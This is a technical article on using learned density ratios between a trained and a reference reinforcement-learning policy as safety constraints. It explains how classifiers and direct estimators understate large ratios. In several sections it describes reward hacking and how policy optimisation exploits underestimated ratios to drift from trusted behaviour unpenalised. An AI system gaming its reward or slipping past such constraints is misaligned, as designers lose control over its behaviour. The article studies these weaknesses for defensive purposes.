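# Learned density ratios as safety constraints in policy optimization: when the estimates can be trusted

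## What a density ratio measures and what a safety constraint asks of it

A density ratio is the probability of a point under one distribution divided by its probability under another. In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns which actions earn reward by trial and error, density ratios measure how far a newly trained program has moved from one that its designers already trust. Designers can turn that measurement into a safety constraint by lowering the reward wherever the ratio is large, or by forbidding large ratios outright. They do this because people have watched the trusted program work and know roughly what goes wrong and how often, but know very little about situations it never enters. Outside toy problems, nobody can write down the relevant ratio, so engineers have to estimate it from samples, and the constraint can fail if the estimate is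 wrong.

### Where a policy spends its time

Theorists usually describe the setting as a Markov decision process. At each time step, an agent observes a state $s$, takes an action $a$, receives a reward $R(s,a)$ and moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend only on $s$ and $a$. The agent chooses actions by following a policy $\pi$, which assigns a probability $\pi(a \mid s)$ to each action in each state. A discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 gives a reward $t$ steps ahead a weight of $\gamma^t$, so later rewards count for less. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward 100 steps ahead counts for about 37% as much as an immediate one.

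The occupancy measure of a policy is the discounted share of time it spends in each state-action pair:

$$\mu_\pi(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\left[m_0(s,a) + \gamma\, m_1(s,a) + \gamma^2 m_2(s,a) + \cdots\right]$$

Here $m_t(s,a)$ is the probability that an agent following $\pi$ is in state $s$ and takes action $a$ at time $t$. The factor $1-\gamma$ makes the occupancy $\mu_\pi$ add up to one over all state-action pairs. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) scales the policy's return (its expected discounted reward) by the same factor, which makes it the average of $R(s,a)$ under $\mu_\pi$. Occupancy is therefore attractive to constrain, because two policies with the same occupancy earn the same return under every reward function of state and action, including the one the designers meant but failed to write down.

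It also makes occupancy hard to know. The measure factors into $\mu_\pi(s,a) = d_\pi(s)\,\pi(a \mid s)$, where $d_\pi(s)$ is the share of time in state $s$, and *Distributionally-Constrained Policy Optimization via Unbalanced Optimal Transport* (2021) gives the balance condition that these shares satisfy:

$$d_\pi(s') = (1-\gamma)\,p_0(s') + \gamma \sum_{s,a} P(s' \mid s,a)\,\mu_\pi(s,a)$$

Time in a state comes from episodes that start there, with probability $p_0$, and from the discounted inflow from earlier states. Computing that inflow requires the environment's transition probabilities $P$, which are unknown in most applications.

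### Action ratios and occupancy ratios

Call the trusted policy the reference policy, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The action ratio compares what the two policies do once they are in a given state, $\pi(a \mid s)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)$. The occupancy ratio compares how often they get there and do it:

$$w(s,a) = \frac{\mu_\pi(s,a)}{\mu_{\text{ref}}(s,a)} = \frac{d_\pi(s)}{d_{\text{ref}}(s)} \cdot \frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)}$$

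If both policies are neural networks that output probabilities, the action ratio can be computed exactly with one division. The state ratio is harder to compute because it also depends on the transition probabilities. *Breaking the Curse of Horizon* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2018) points out that practitioners often have both policies but typically have no access to these probabilities. *Global Optimality for Constrained Exploration via Penalty Regularization* (2026) identifies reliable estimation of the occupancy measure as the main bottleneck in continuous state spaces.

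The action ratio and the occupancy ratio can differ enormously. If the reference policy chooses an action with probability 0.01 and the trained policy chooses it with probability 0.02, the action ratio is 2. For a state that the agent can reach only by choosing such an action ten times in a row, the occupancy ratio is $2^{10}$, or 1,024, because the discounting and the environment's own probabilities are the same for both policies and cancel. In practice neither policy would reach that state, since the reference policy's chance is $10^{-20}$. The difference matters more when the actions are more common. If the reference policy takes each of the ten steps with probability 0.5 and the trained policy with 0.99, no action ratio exceeds 1.98, yet the trained policy reaches the state in about 90% of attempts and the reference policy in about 0.1%.

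The product rule works there because only one route leads to the state. When several routes lead to a state, its ratio is an average of the products along those routes, weighted by how often the reference policy arrives by each one, and the weights depend on the unknown transitions. Averaging can also cancel large action ratios completely. In an example from Liu and colleagues, states lie on a ring, the reference policy moves clockwise with some probability, and the other policy moves counterclockwise with the same probability. If that probability is 0.9, every counterclockwise step has an action ratio of 9. But in the long run each policy divides its time equally among the states, so the state ratio is exactly 1.

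A limit on actions alone therefore gives weak control over which states a policy visits. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) bounds the shift in state occupancy by a multiple of the average difference between the two policies' action probabilities. When both are measured in total variation (the amount of probability that must be moved to turn one distribution into the other), the multiple is $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$, or 99 at $\gamma = 0.99$. The bound therefore allows a shift of one percentage point of action probability in every state to change where the policy spends 99% of its time. This is a worst case, and the change will be far smaller in most environments.

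Laidlaw and colleagues construct a deliberately unfavourable case. In one state, the reference policy takes a rare action with probability $1-\gamma$, and that action leads permanently to a state which the written reward favours and the true reward penalises. The trained policy doubles the probability. At $\gamma = 0.99$ the probability rises from 0.01 to 0.02, and time in the bad state rises by about a third. As $\gamma$ approaches 1, the change in occupancy persists while the average difference between the action distributions shrinks to zero. So for any penalty on that difference, however steep, there is an environment in which the harmful policy still scores higher than the reference policy after the penalty. Their theorem covers all f-divergences, which include the usual penalties.

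### Averages of ratios

A constraint often works with a single number that summarises the ratio over all points. Two summaries dominate. The KL divergence is the average log-ratio (the natural logarithm of the ratio, in units called nats), and the chi-squared divergence is the average ratio minus one. Both averages run over the points that the trained policy visits:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(\mu_\pi \parallel \mu_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{\mu_\pi}\left[\log w(s,a)\right], \qquad \chi^2(\mu_\pi \parallel \mu_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{\mu_\pi}\left[w(s,a)\right] - 1$$

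Both are zero when the policies have the same occupancy and infinite when coverage fails, meaning that the trained policy spends time where the reference policy spends none.

The KL and chi-squared divergences treat large ratios very differently. Suppose the trained policy spends 1% of its time at points with a ratio of 1,024, which is a log-ratio of 6.9 nats. Those points add 0.07 to the KL divergence and 10.24 to the chi-squared divergence. Laidlaw and colleagues consider chi-squared the better guard against strange behaviour for this reason, since its penalty grows exponentially with the log-ratio and the KL penalty grows only linearly. But the same growth makes chi-squared more sensitive to errors in an estimated ratio. If the estimated log-ratio is one nat too low at those points, their contribution to the KL divergence falls by 0.01, while their contribution to chi-squared falls from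 10.24 to less than 4.

### Why a classifier's output is a log-ratio

The common way to estimate the ratio of two occupancy measures is to train a classifier, rather than to estimate each measure separately and divide. *Non-Adversarial Imitation Learning and its Connections to Adversarial Methods* (2020) repeats the standard argument that estimating both densities is harder than necessary, because they determine the ratio but cannot be recovered from it.

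Collect equally many points from the trained policy, with distribution $p$, and from the reference policy, with distribution $q$. Train a network, usually known as a discriminator, to guess which policy each point came from. The network outputs a number $d(x)$, and $1/(1+e^{-d(x)})$ is its probability that $x$ came from the trained policy. The usual classification loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(d) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p}\left[\log\left(1+e^{-d(x)}\right)\right] + \mathbb{E}_{x \sim q}\left[\log\left(1+e^{d(x)}\right)\right]$$

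If the network is flexible enough, one can minimise this separately at each point. The contribution of $x$ is $p\log(1+e^{-d}) + q\log(1+e^{d})$, whose derivative with respect to $d$ is

$$\frac{q\,e^{d} - p}{1+e^{d}}$$

This is zero when $e^{d} = p/q$. The best output is therefore $d^*(x) = \log\left(p(x)/q(x)\right)$, exactly the log-ratio.

In *Generative Adversarial Nets*, which introduced training a sample generator against a discriminator, Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014) derived the same optimum in the form $p/(p+q)$ and calculated the value of the objective there. In terms of the loss above, the minimum is $2\log 2$, about 1.386, when the two distributions are identical and the classifier can only guess, and it falls towards zero as they separate.

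The derivation in *NAS-X* (2023) shows that training a discriminator on unequal sample sizes adds a constant to its output, the logarithm of the ratio of the two sample sizes. With ten reference points for every point from the trained policy, an uncorrected discriminator underestimates every ratio by a factor of ten. Subtracting the constant from the output corrects this.

A subtler problem is that the discriminator's loss can barely change even when its estimate of the ratio is far off. In the earlier example, the ratio is 1,024 in a region where the trained policy spends 1% of its time. If the discriminator estimates the ratio there as 100, the probability it assigns falls from 99.9% to 99.0%, and the total loss rises by about 0.00007. That error is negligible for classification, but a penalty built on the ratio would use a value about ten times too low and so be too permissive.

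### Weighting, penalising, limiting

What an estimate must get right depends on how it is used. The oldest use is to weight data. Since $\mathbb{E}_{\mu_\pi}[R] = \mathbb{E}_{\mu_{\text{ref}}}[w R]$, an analyst can estimate the return of an untried policy by reweighting data from a reference policy. The policy under evaluation stays fixed, the ratio matters only at points in the reference data, and errors in opposite directions can cancel in the average.

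A penalty instead subtracts from the reward an amount that grows with the ratio, and the policy is trained on the reduced reward. Laidlaw and colleagues use an estimated occupancy ratio this way to prevent reward hacking, in which a policy scores well on the written reward and badly on the intended one. The estimate must then be accurate at the points the trained policy visits, and the policy responds to the estimate even where it is wrong.

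A hard limit forbids ratios above some value $c$. Such a limit on the occupancy ratio would be very useful because it bounds the trained policy's expected cost even when the designer does not know what the cost is. If $w(s,a) \le c$ everywhere, then for any cost that is never negative, the trained policy's expected cost is at most $c$ times the reference policy's. For example, if the reference policy causes some accident at a rate of one in a million and the limit is 10, the trained policy causes it at a rate of at most ten in a million.

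Training algorithms mostly limit action ratios, because these can be computed exactly. *Bounded Ratio Reinforcement Learning* (Ao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) requires the action ratio to lie between $1-\epsilon$ and $1+\epsilon$ for every action in every state. This ratio compares the new policy with the one before the latest update, so drift from a fixed reference policy can build up over many updates. Even within one update, the ratios multiply across steps, so a limit of 1.2 per action permits a ratio of 6.2 after ten steps and about 9,000 after fifty.

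Other methods relax the limit to an average. The theory behind *Trust Region Policy Optimization* (2015) calls for a bound on the KL divergence between action distributions at every state. The practical algorithm instead bounds the mean over visited states, and in the paper's experiments it performed about as well as a version with the stricter rule. *Group Adaptive Clipping Policy Optimization* (2026) makes the same substitution for tractability. Performance is a poor test of safety here, because a mean of 0.01 nats is compatible with a divergence of 10 nats, or a geometric mean ratio in the tens of thousands, in states that take up a thousandth of the time.

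Achiam and colleagues combine a mean limit of this sort with an explicit cap on expected cost, and prove a bound on how far an update can overshoot the cap. The bound grows as $1/(1-\gamma)^2$, which is 10,000 at $\gamma = 0.99$, even though every action ratio in the calculation is exact. They also describe a more cautious update that provably respects the cap, but don't use it because its steps would be too small to be useful.

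So a designer who wants real control over where the policy goes has to learn the occupancy ratio. The large ratios are the ones that matter for safety, but reference samples are scarce where the ratio is large. The average of $w$ over the reference policy's points is always 1, so at most a thousandth of those points can have a ratio of 1,000 or more. In the running example, the trained policy spends 1% of its time in a region where the ratio is 1,024, so a reference sample of 100,000 points contains about one point from that region.

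Each policy update also changes $\mu_\pi$, and therefore the correct density ratio. Goodfellow and colleagues noted the corresponding problem for generators. The discriminator stays near its optimum only as long as the generator changes slowly, and training the generator too much between discriminator updates can ruin the result. If a policy doubles the probability of each of ten successive actions after the last discriminator update, an estimate of 1 that was correct before the change is now wrong by a factor of $2^{10} = 1{,}024$.

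### Two errors with unequal costs

An estimate that is too high makes the constraint stricter than intended, so the policy avoids harmless behaviour and earns less reward than it could. The lost reward tempts designers to weaken the penalty, but the policy stays close to behaviour that people know. An estimate that is too low lets the policy move into places where the reference policy hardly ever goes, with only a fraction of the intended penalty.

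Even when an estimator has no overall bias, optimisation favours courses of action whose ratios it underestimates. Suppose 1,000 courses of action earn the same reward and all have a true log-ratio of 3 nats, a ratio of about 20, and that the estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1 nat. Training that maximises reward minus penalty ends up at the course of action with the lowest estimate. The lowest of 1,000 such errors is typically about 3.2 nats below zero, so the estimated ratio for that course of action is about 0.8. The estimate therefore implies that the policy has moved to behaviour slightly rarer than under the reference policy, when the behaviour is actually about twenty times more common. Real errors are seldom independent and real rewards are never all equal, so the numbers will differ, but the effect will be in the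 same direction.

Retraining the discriminator can correct a penalty that is too low. Once the policy moves to a point with such a penalty, it produces more samples there, which the discriminator can learn from in the next round. Whether the correction comes in time depends on how thoroughly each round trains the discriminator. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, found that the published occupancy-penalty code gave the discriminator only a few gradient updates per round, which left its ratios inaccurate, and that the resulting policies still visited regions the reference policy rarely covers. When they trained the discriminator more fully, the policies spent significantly less time at points absent from the reference data.

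## Classifiers and direct estimators on two Gaussians

Nobody can say how good an estimated density ratio is without knowing the true one, so it helps to begin with a problem where the true ratio has a formula. Describe every situation by one number $x$. Let the trained policy's occupancy be $p = N(m,1)$, a normal distribution with mean $m$ and standard deviation 1, and let the reference policy's occupancy be $q = N(-m,1)$. Choi, Liao and Ermon (2021), in *Featurized Density Ratio Estimation*, use this pair to explain why classifiers go wrong when two distributions lie far apart. The squares in the exponents cancel, which leaves

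$$\log\frac{p(x)}{q(x)} = -\frac{(x-m)^2-(x+m)^2}{2} = 2mx$$

The log-ratio is a straight line through the origin with slope $2m$. Its average over $p$ is the KL divergence, $2m^2$. Averaging the ratio over $p$ and subtracting 1 gives the chi-squared divergence, $e^{4m^2}-1$.

| $m$ | KL divergence (nats) | Chi-squared divergence | Ratio at the trained policy's mean | Ratio exceeded at 1% of the trained policy's points | Error rate of the best possible classifier |
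|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.7 | 1.6 | 17 | 31% |
| 1 | 2 | 54 | 7.4 | 775 | 16% |
| 2 | 8 | 8.9 million | 2,980 | 33 million | 2.3% |

The chi-squared column grows so fast because very rare points dominate it. The product $p(x)\,e^{2mx}$ is proportional to a normal density centred on $3m$, so at $m=2$ half of the chi-squared divergence comes from $x$ above 6. Only about one in 32,000 samples from the trained policy falls there, so averaging even the exact ratio over 10,000 samples would give the wrong answer.

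### Where a logistic classifier gets its accuracy

Now train a discriminator on samples from $p$ and $q$ with the usual classification loss. To see how strongly the loss resists a small error in the log-ratio, take its second derivative with respect to the output at the optimum. At a point with ratio $r$ this is

$$(p+q)\,\frac{r}{(1+r)^2} = \frac{pq}{p+q}$$

The factor $p+q$ measures how many samples fall near the point, and $r/(1+r)^2$ is the curvature each one contributes. This curvature is 0.25 at a ratio of 1, about 0.01 at a ratio of 100 and about 0.0003 at 2,980. The product is large only where both policies produce samples. At $m=2$, a small error adds 200 times less to the loss at $x=2$, the centre of the trained policy's distribution, than at $x=0$, which both policies seldom visit.

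A logistic classifier therefore learns the ratio where the two policies overlap, and its estimates further out depend on the model's functional form. A linear model $w_0 + w_1x$ still has the right form there, because the true log-ratio is also linear. With 10,000 points from each policy at $m=2$, standard large-sample theory gives the slope of 4 a standard error of about 0.1, so the estimated log-ratio at the trained policy's mean is 8, give or take 0.2.

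A neural network's output doesn't have to be a straight line, and the loss then does very little to prevent large errors in the ratio. If the output follows the true log ratio up to 7 nats and stays flat beyond that, the loss rises by only about 0.0004 from its minimum of 0.12. But the estimated ratio is at least 148 times too low for the 16% of the trained policy's points that lie above $x=3$.

At $m=4$ even the straight-line model fails. Only about three points in 100,000 fall on the wrong side of zero, so in more than half of all draws of 10,000 points from each policy, every trained-policy point is positive and every reference point is negative. Making the slope steeper then always lowers the loss, so $w_1$ grows without bound, although the correct value is 8. Choi and colleagues show that the number of samples needed to avoid this grows exponentially in $m^2$.

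Training also slows down well before samples in the overlap run out. *Analyzing and Improving the Optimization Landscape of Noise-Contrastive Estimation* (2021) studies almost the same two-Gaussian setup and finds that the loss and its derivatives can be exponentially small. They share the same exponential factor, so dividing each gradient by its length cancels that factor, and the number of training steps then grows only as the sixth power of the distance between the means. This fixes the slow optimisation but doesn't add the samples missing from the overlap.

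### Which way the errors go

Classifiers can overestimate large ratios as well as underestimate them. When an unregularised classifier is trained to convergence on separable data, its estimated ratio goes to infinity wherever $x$ is positive. But people rarely train classifiers that way, and the usual precautions mostly bias the estimates downward.

Early stopping leaves an estimate near its starting value. Awaya, Xu and Ma (2025), in *Two-sample Comparison through Additive Tree Models for Density Ratios*, point this out for boosting, which builds a model by adding many small decision trees and stops before the loss reaches its minimum. They add that when the samples differ in size, a boosted classifier's starting ratio is typically not 1, because the classifier starts from a probability of one half, which is then corrected for sample size. With ten reference points for every trained-policy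 point, the estimate starts from a ratio of 10, which errs towards caution. With the proportions reversed, it starts from 0.1, and an under-trained classifier would make the policy appear to have moved into behaviour ten times more typical of the reference policy.

Weight decay, which shrinks a network's parameters towards zero during training, has a similar effect. Ebihara, Miyagawa and colleagues (2023), in *Toward Asymptotic Optimality*, drew sequences of 50 points from one of two 128-dimensional Gaussians, so that they knew every log-ratio exactly. The average log-ratio of a full sequence is 50 nats in their easier setting and 200 nats in the harder one. In the harder setting, the estimates from existing networks levelled off below the true values. Errors grew with the strength of the weight decay, and layer normalisation, which rescales a network's internal values, made most of the models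 worse. The error persisted when the team increased the training set from 80,000 sequences to a million. They got better results by replacing an activation function that flattens out with one that keeps growing like a square root.

*Distributional Evaluation of Generative Models via Relative Density Ratio* (Xu, Wei and Ma, 2025) gives direct evidence of underestimation on one-dimensional Gaussians. Xu and colleagues trained a small four-layer network on 1,000 draws from each distribution, using a loss that fits the ratio directly, and moved the means apart. Where $q$ was close to zero and $p$ was not, the estimated ratio could fall far below the true one. With the means 8 apart, the network's estimate of the squared Hellinger distance (a measure of separation that reaches 1 when two distributions don't overlap) was still far from 1. They attribute this to extrapolation, since networks of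 this common type continue in a straight line beyond their data. If the output is the ratio itself, that line soon falls far below the true ratio, which grows exponentially. A straight line is exactly right for the log-ratio of these two Gaussians, so the test favors networks that output the log-ratio instead.

In practice, the bias depends on how training ends. Most working discriminators are regularised, stopped early, or given bounded outputs (a log-ratio capped at 10 nats can't express a ratio above about 22,000), so they tend to underestimate large ratios. For a safety constraint, underestimating the ratio is worse than overestimating it.

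### The density chasm

Rhodes, Xu and Gutmann (2020) gave this failure its usual name, the density chasm, in *Telescoping Density-Ratio Estimation*. When two distributions are far apart, a classifier can separate them almost perfectly and still estimate their density ratio poorly. In their experiments, classifiers typically estimated the ratio well when the KL divergence was below about 20 nats, but their estimates were often severely inaccurate above that.

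In the two-Gaussian problem, 20 nats corresponds to $m \approx 3.2$, a separation that would be obvious on a plot. It is much harder to notice in many dimensions. Forty independent coordinates, each with $m=0.5$ as in the top row of the table, also add up to 20 nats, but no single coordinate would look odd.

To find out why, Rhodes and colleagues built a problem in which only the sample could cause the error. Both distributions were Gaussian, with a standard deviation of $10^{-6}$ for $p$ and 1 for $q$. Their one-parameter model contained the true ratio, which rules out a bad model, and they found the minimum of the loss by grid search, which rules out a bad optimiser. With 10,000 samples, the minimum was still far from the true value. Over the range they plotted, the error fell only linearly as the number of samples grew exponentially. The KL divergence in this problem is about 13 nats,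 so staying below 20, a rule of thumb from particular experiments, does not guarantee a good estimate.

In *Estimating the Density Ratio between Distributions with High Discrepancy*, Srivastava, Han and colleagues (2023) trained a single classifier on six pairs of Gaussians in 40 to 320 dimensions, with true divergences between 20 and 240 nats. Its estimates ranged from 11 to 29. It returned 25 for the pair with a true value of 240, almost the same as for the pair at 136. A designer who watched only the estimate would see the policy drift to about 25 nats and apparently stop.

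### Estimators that skip the classifier

A direct estimator fits the ratio $\hat r$ itself. The Kullback–Leibler Importance Estimation Procedure, or KLIEP, multiplies the reference distribution by $\hat r$ and makes the result as close as possible to the trained policy's distribution in KL divergence. That amounts to

$$\max_{\hat r}\ \mathbb{E}_{p}\left[\log \hat r(x)\right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_{q}\left[\hat r(x)\right] = 1$$

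The variational KL bound turns the constraint into a penalty. For any positive function $\hat r$,

$$D_{\text{KL}}(p \parallel q) \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{p}\left[\log \hat r(x)\right] + 1 - \mathbb{E}_{q}\left[\hat r(x)\right]$$

with equality when $\hat r$ is the true ratio. Maximising the right-hand side yields an estimate of the divergence and of the ratio together.

Least-squares importance fitting, or LSIF, minimises the average squared error of the ratio over the reference distribution. The true ratio is unknown, but expanding the square makes the problem disappear:

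$$\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{q}\left[(\hat r - r)^2\right] = \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{q}\left[\hat r^2\right] - \mathbb{E}_{p}\left[\hat r\right] + \text{constant}$$

The cross term $\mathbb{E}_q[\hat r\, r]$ equals $\mathbb{E}_p[\hat r]$, so it can be estimated from samples without knowing $r$. The unconstrained version, uLSIF, drops the requirement that $\hat r$ be non-negative. When $\hat r$ is a weighted sum of fixed functions, fitting it then only requires solving a system of linear equations. The same loss equals the variational bound for the chi-squared divergence up to a constant factor and shift.

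Kernel mean matching works with moments instead. It looks for weights on the reference samples that make their weighted averages of many smooth features equal to the trained policy's averages. With $k$ a kernel, a function that measures how close two points are, it minimises

$$\left\| \mathbb{E}_{q}\left[k(x,\cdot)\,\hat r(x)\right] - \mathbb{E}_{p}\left[k(x,\cdot)\right] \right\|^2$$

The oldest approach is to smooth each sample into a density and divide. *Local polynomial density ratio estimation* (2026) develops a family of local estimators, the simplest of which does this with the same bandwidth (smoothing width) for both densities. For the two Gaussians, smoothing with a Gaussian kernel of bandwidth $h$ raises each variance from 1 to $1+h^2$, so the slope of the log-ratio falls from $2m$ to $2m/(1+h^2)$. At $m=2$ and $h=0.5$, the log-ratio at the trained policy's mean drops from 8 to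 6.4, so the estimator understates the ratio by a factor of about 5 even with unlimited data.

Another kernel estimator has a fixed upper limit on the ratios it can return. It replaces each point with its percentile among the reference samples, which makes the reference distribution uniform. The density of the trained policy's points on that scale is then the ratio itself, and a kernel can estimate it. Okuno (2023), in *A multivariate adaptation of direct kernel estimator of density ratio*, extends the idea to several dimensions and notes that the estimate cannot exceed the kernel's peak height divided by $h^d$, where $h$ is the bandwidth and $d$ is the number of dimensions. For a box-shaped kernel with a peak of 1 and $h=0.1$, the limit is 10 in one dimension and 100 in two. The true ratio at the trained policy's mean is 2,980 when $m=2$. In Okuno's tests, the estimator missed large ratios,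 and he doesn't consider it practical in its present form.

*Robust Simulation Based Inference* (2025) calls it an open question whether, in general, it is better to estimate two densities or just their ratio. It attributes the current preference for ratios partly to the fact that a ratio can be simple even when both densities are complicated. Two policies in the same environment are a good example, because their occupancies share most of their structure, which cancels in the ratio.

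### What each loss pays for

All the losses above except kernel mean matching belong to one family. Zellinger (2024), in *Binary Losses for Density Ratio Estimation*, credits Sugiyama and colleagues with the observation that many ratio estimators minimise a Bregman divergence, and Menon and Ong with a proof that classification losses fit the same pattern. A Bregman divergence measures the gap between a convex function $\phi$ and its tangent:

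$$B_\phi(r,\hat r) = \mathbb{E}_{q}\left[\phi(r)-\phi(\hat r)-\phi'(\hat r)\,(r-\hat r)\right]$$

The second derivative $\phi''(c)$ shows how heavily the loss weighs an error in a ratio of size $c$. In Zellinger's list of the standard methods, it decreases as $c$ grows for most of them and is constant for least squares, so none of them weighs errors in large ratios more heavily than errors in small ones.

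The weight $\phi''(c)$ applies to errors in the ratio itself, averaged over reference points. For a penalty on the log-ratio, the relevant weight is how much a small error in nats adds to the loss at a point the trained policy visits. Converting from ratio errors to log-ratio errors multiplies the weight by $c^2$, and switching from reference points to trained-policy points divides it by $c$, which leaves $c\,\phi''(c)$. The last column of the table gives this weight at a ratio of 100 divided by its value at a ratio of 1.

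| Method | Loss to minimise | $\phi''(c)$ | Relative cost at ratio 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic classifier | $\mathbb{E}_p[\log(1+1/\hat r)] + \mathbb{E}_q[\log(1+\hat r)]$ | $1/(c(1+c))$ | 0.02 |
| Boosting loss | $\mathbb{E}_p[\hat r^{-1/2}] + \mathbb{E}_q[\hat r^{1/2}]$ | $c^{-3/2}$ | 0.1 |
| KLIEP and variational KL | $\mathbb{E}_q[\hat r] - \mathbb{E}_p[\log \hat r]$ | $1/c$ | 1 |
| Least squares | $\tfrac12\mathbb{E}_q[\hat r^2] - \mathbb{E}_p[\hat r]$ | $1$ | 100 |

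On this count the KL losses look ideal for a KL penalty, since they weight a one-nat error equally wherever the trained policy goes, and least squares looks ideal for a chi-squared penalty. But every loss relies on reference samples to hold the estimate down. If $m=1$, a mild separation of 2 nats, and we draw 1,000 points from each policy, about 23 of the trained policy's points will lie above $x=3$, and almost certainly none of the reference policy's will. With a flexible model, nothing in the data then stops $\hat r$ from growing there. Each unopposed point pushes the log-ratio up with strength $1/(1+\hat r)$ for the logistic loss, 1 for the KL losses and $\hat r$ for least squares. These quantities also produced the last column, so the more a loss favours accuracy at large ratios, the harder it pushes the estimate up where reference samples are missing.

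In an experiment, Zellinger fitted a one-dimensional Gaussian ratio by kernel least squares, and the estimates exploded with ten samples in total and weak regularisation. Stronger regularisation prevents the explosion but pulls the fitted function towards zero, which brings back underestimation. The logistic loss usually looks stable, which partly explains its popularity, but this is because it only weakly penalises errors at large ratios, the values a constraint depends on.

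Zellinger derives losses whose weight grows with the ratio, including one with $\phi''(c) = e^{2c}$. When the estimated ratios were used as data weights in a regression, this loss brought the squared error on the target distribution below 0.040, compared with more than 0.067 for logistic regression. In 484 tasks that used estimated ratios to choose settings for neural networks, it was among the best in 56% of comparisons, compared with 23% for kernel least squares and 13% for logistic regression. Its accuracy gains over the next best method were mostly a percentage point or less. The use of this exponentially weighted loss for safety is doubtful because the fitted function must equal $e^{2r}/2$, which overflows double-precision arithmetic once the ratio passes about 355. The polynomial weights in the same paper grow more slowly and avoid this problem.

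Awaya and colleagues recently applied the boosting loss directly to the ratio, under the name balancing loss. They average the loss separately over each sample, so the estimate starts at a ratio of 1 whatever the sample sizes. In nearly all settings, their estimates were more accurate than those of a boosted classifier built from the same kind of trees, most clearly when the sample sizes were unequal. Their Bayesian version also gives an uncertainty range for each estimated ratio. A designer could reduce the risk of underestimating the ratio by penalising the upper end of that range instead of the middle, provided the range is reliable where reference data are sparse.

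Xu and colleagues use the same loss but estimate $2p/(p+q)$, which never exceeds 2 and never has a zero denominator. This works well for their purpose, which is finding where an image generator departs from real data. It is weak as a constraint because it barely separates large ratios. A ratio of 100 becomes 1.980 and a ratio of 1,000 becomes 1.998, so an error in the second decimal place can hide a tenfold difference.

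### Bridging the gap

If a classifier fails because the two samples are too easy to tell apart, one can give it harder problems. Telescoping, the method that Rhodes and colleagues propose, inserts intermediate distributions between $p = p_0$ and $q = p_K$ and multiplies the ratios of neighbours:

$$\frac{p_0(x)}{p_K(x)} = \frac{p_0(x)}{p_1(x)}\cdot\frac{p_1(x)}{p_2(x)}\cdots\frac{p_{K-1}(x)}{p_K(x)}$$

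An intermediate sample is $\sqrt{1-\alpha^2}\,x_0 + \alpha x_K$, where $x_0$ is a random point from $p$, $x_K$ is a random point from $q$, and $\alpha$ runs from 0 to 1 along the chain. On the two Gaussians, this keeps the variance at 1 and moves the mean from $m$ to $-m$. At $m=4$, where the data for a single classifier are usually separable, the steps can be chosen to give means of 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4. Each neighbouring pair is then as far apart as the two policies at $m=1$. The KL divergence between neighbours is 2 nats, compared with 32 between $p$ and $q$, and about 1,600 of every 10,000 points fall on the wrong side of the midpoint.

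On the narrow-Gaussian problem, telescoping did better with 100 samples than a single classifier did with 100,000. On a standard 320-dimensional benchmark, it accurately estimated a divergence of 80 nats, while single classifiers became severely inaccurate above 20 nats.

Rhodes and colleagues raised an objection to this method themselves, and Srivastava and colleagues, a group that overlaps with theirs, later developed it into a critique. Each classifier in the chain trains on two neighbouring distributions, but the estimate multiplies all their ratios at the same point. In the four-step chain, the true log-ratio at $x=4$, the trained policy's mean, is 32 nats, and the four classifiers have to contribute 2, 6, 10 and 14 nats. The last one trained on samples centred on −2 and −4, so $x=4$ lies six standard deviations from the nearer centre. For the one before it, the distance is four standard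 deviations. Three quarters of the log-ratio therefore comes from classifiers with practically no training data there. A linear model extrapolates correctly in this case, but a neural network may not.

Rhodes and colleagues did not find the mismatch harmful in their experiments, and suggested that sharing parameters among the classifiers helps. Srivastava and colleagues did find it harmful in a one-dimensional test with means at −1 and 1 and standard deviations of 0.1 and 0.2. Every classifier in the chain was accurate on its own training distribution but inaccurate on samples from $p$ and $q$, and these errors carried over into the product. Yadin, Elata and Michaeli (2024), in *Classification Diffusion Models*, report that telescoping learns the distribution of handwritten digits but fails on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. They attribute the failure to the same mismatch and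 to small errors building up along the chain.

Choi and colleagues train a normalising flow, an invertible neural network, to map the pooled samples onto a standard Gaussian, then estimate the density ratio from the mapped samples. Because the map is invertible, the ratio stays the same. For two Gaussians in the plane with means at (0,0) and (3,3), a separation of 9 nats, the estimates were visibly more accurate with the flow than without it. But Srivastava and colleagues observe that a map that preserves every ratio also preserves the KL divergence. The flow can make the difference between the distributions easier for the classifier to learn, but it can't reduce that divergence.

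The multinomial method of Srivastava and colleagues keeps the intermediate samples and abandons the chain. One classifier learns to sort points into all the classes at once, namely $p$, $q$ and one or more auxiliary distributions that overlap with both. It produces a score $h_c(x)$ for each class and predicts class $c$ with probability proportional to $e^{h_c(x)}$. With equal class sizes, minimising the usual loss gives

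$$\log\frac{p(x)}{q(x)} = h_p(x) - h_q(x)$$

wherever any of the classes has samples. The auxiliary distribution can be something simple and wide, such as a Cauchy distribution, whose heavy tails put training points in the gap and beyond both ends. The table gives the estimates of the KL divergence, in nats, for some of their Gaussian tests.

| Dimensions | True value | Single classifier | Telescoping | Learned features | Multinomial |
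|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 22 | 136 | 15 | 203 |
| 1 | 356 | 20 | 208 | 14 | 360 |
| 40 | 20 | 11 | 15 | 15 | 19 |
| 40 | 100 | 29 | 34 | 14 | 120 |
| 320 | 80 | 23 | 73 | 9 | 88 |
| 320 | 240 | 25 | 100 | 11 | 217 |

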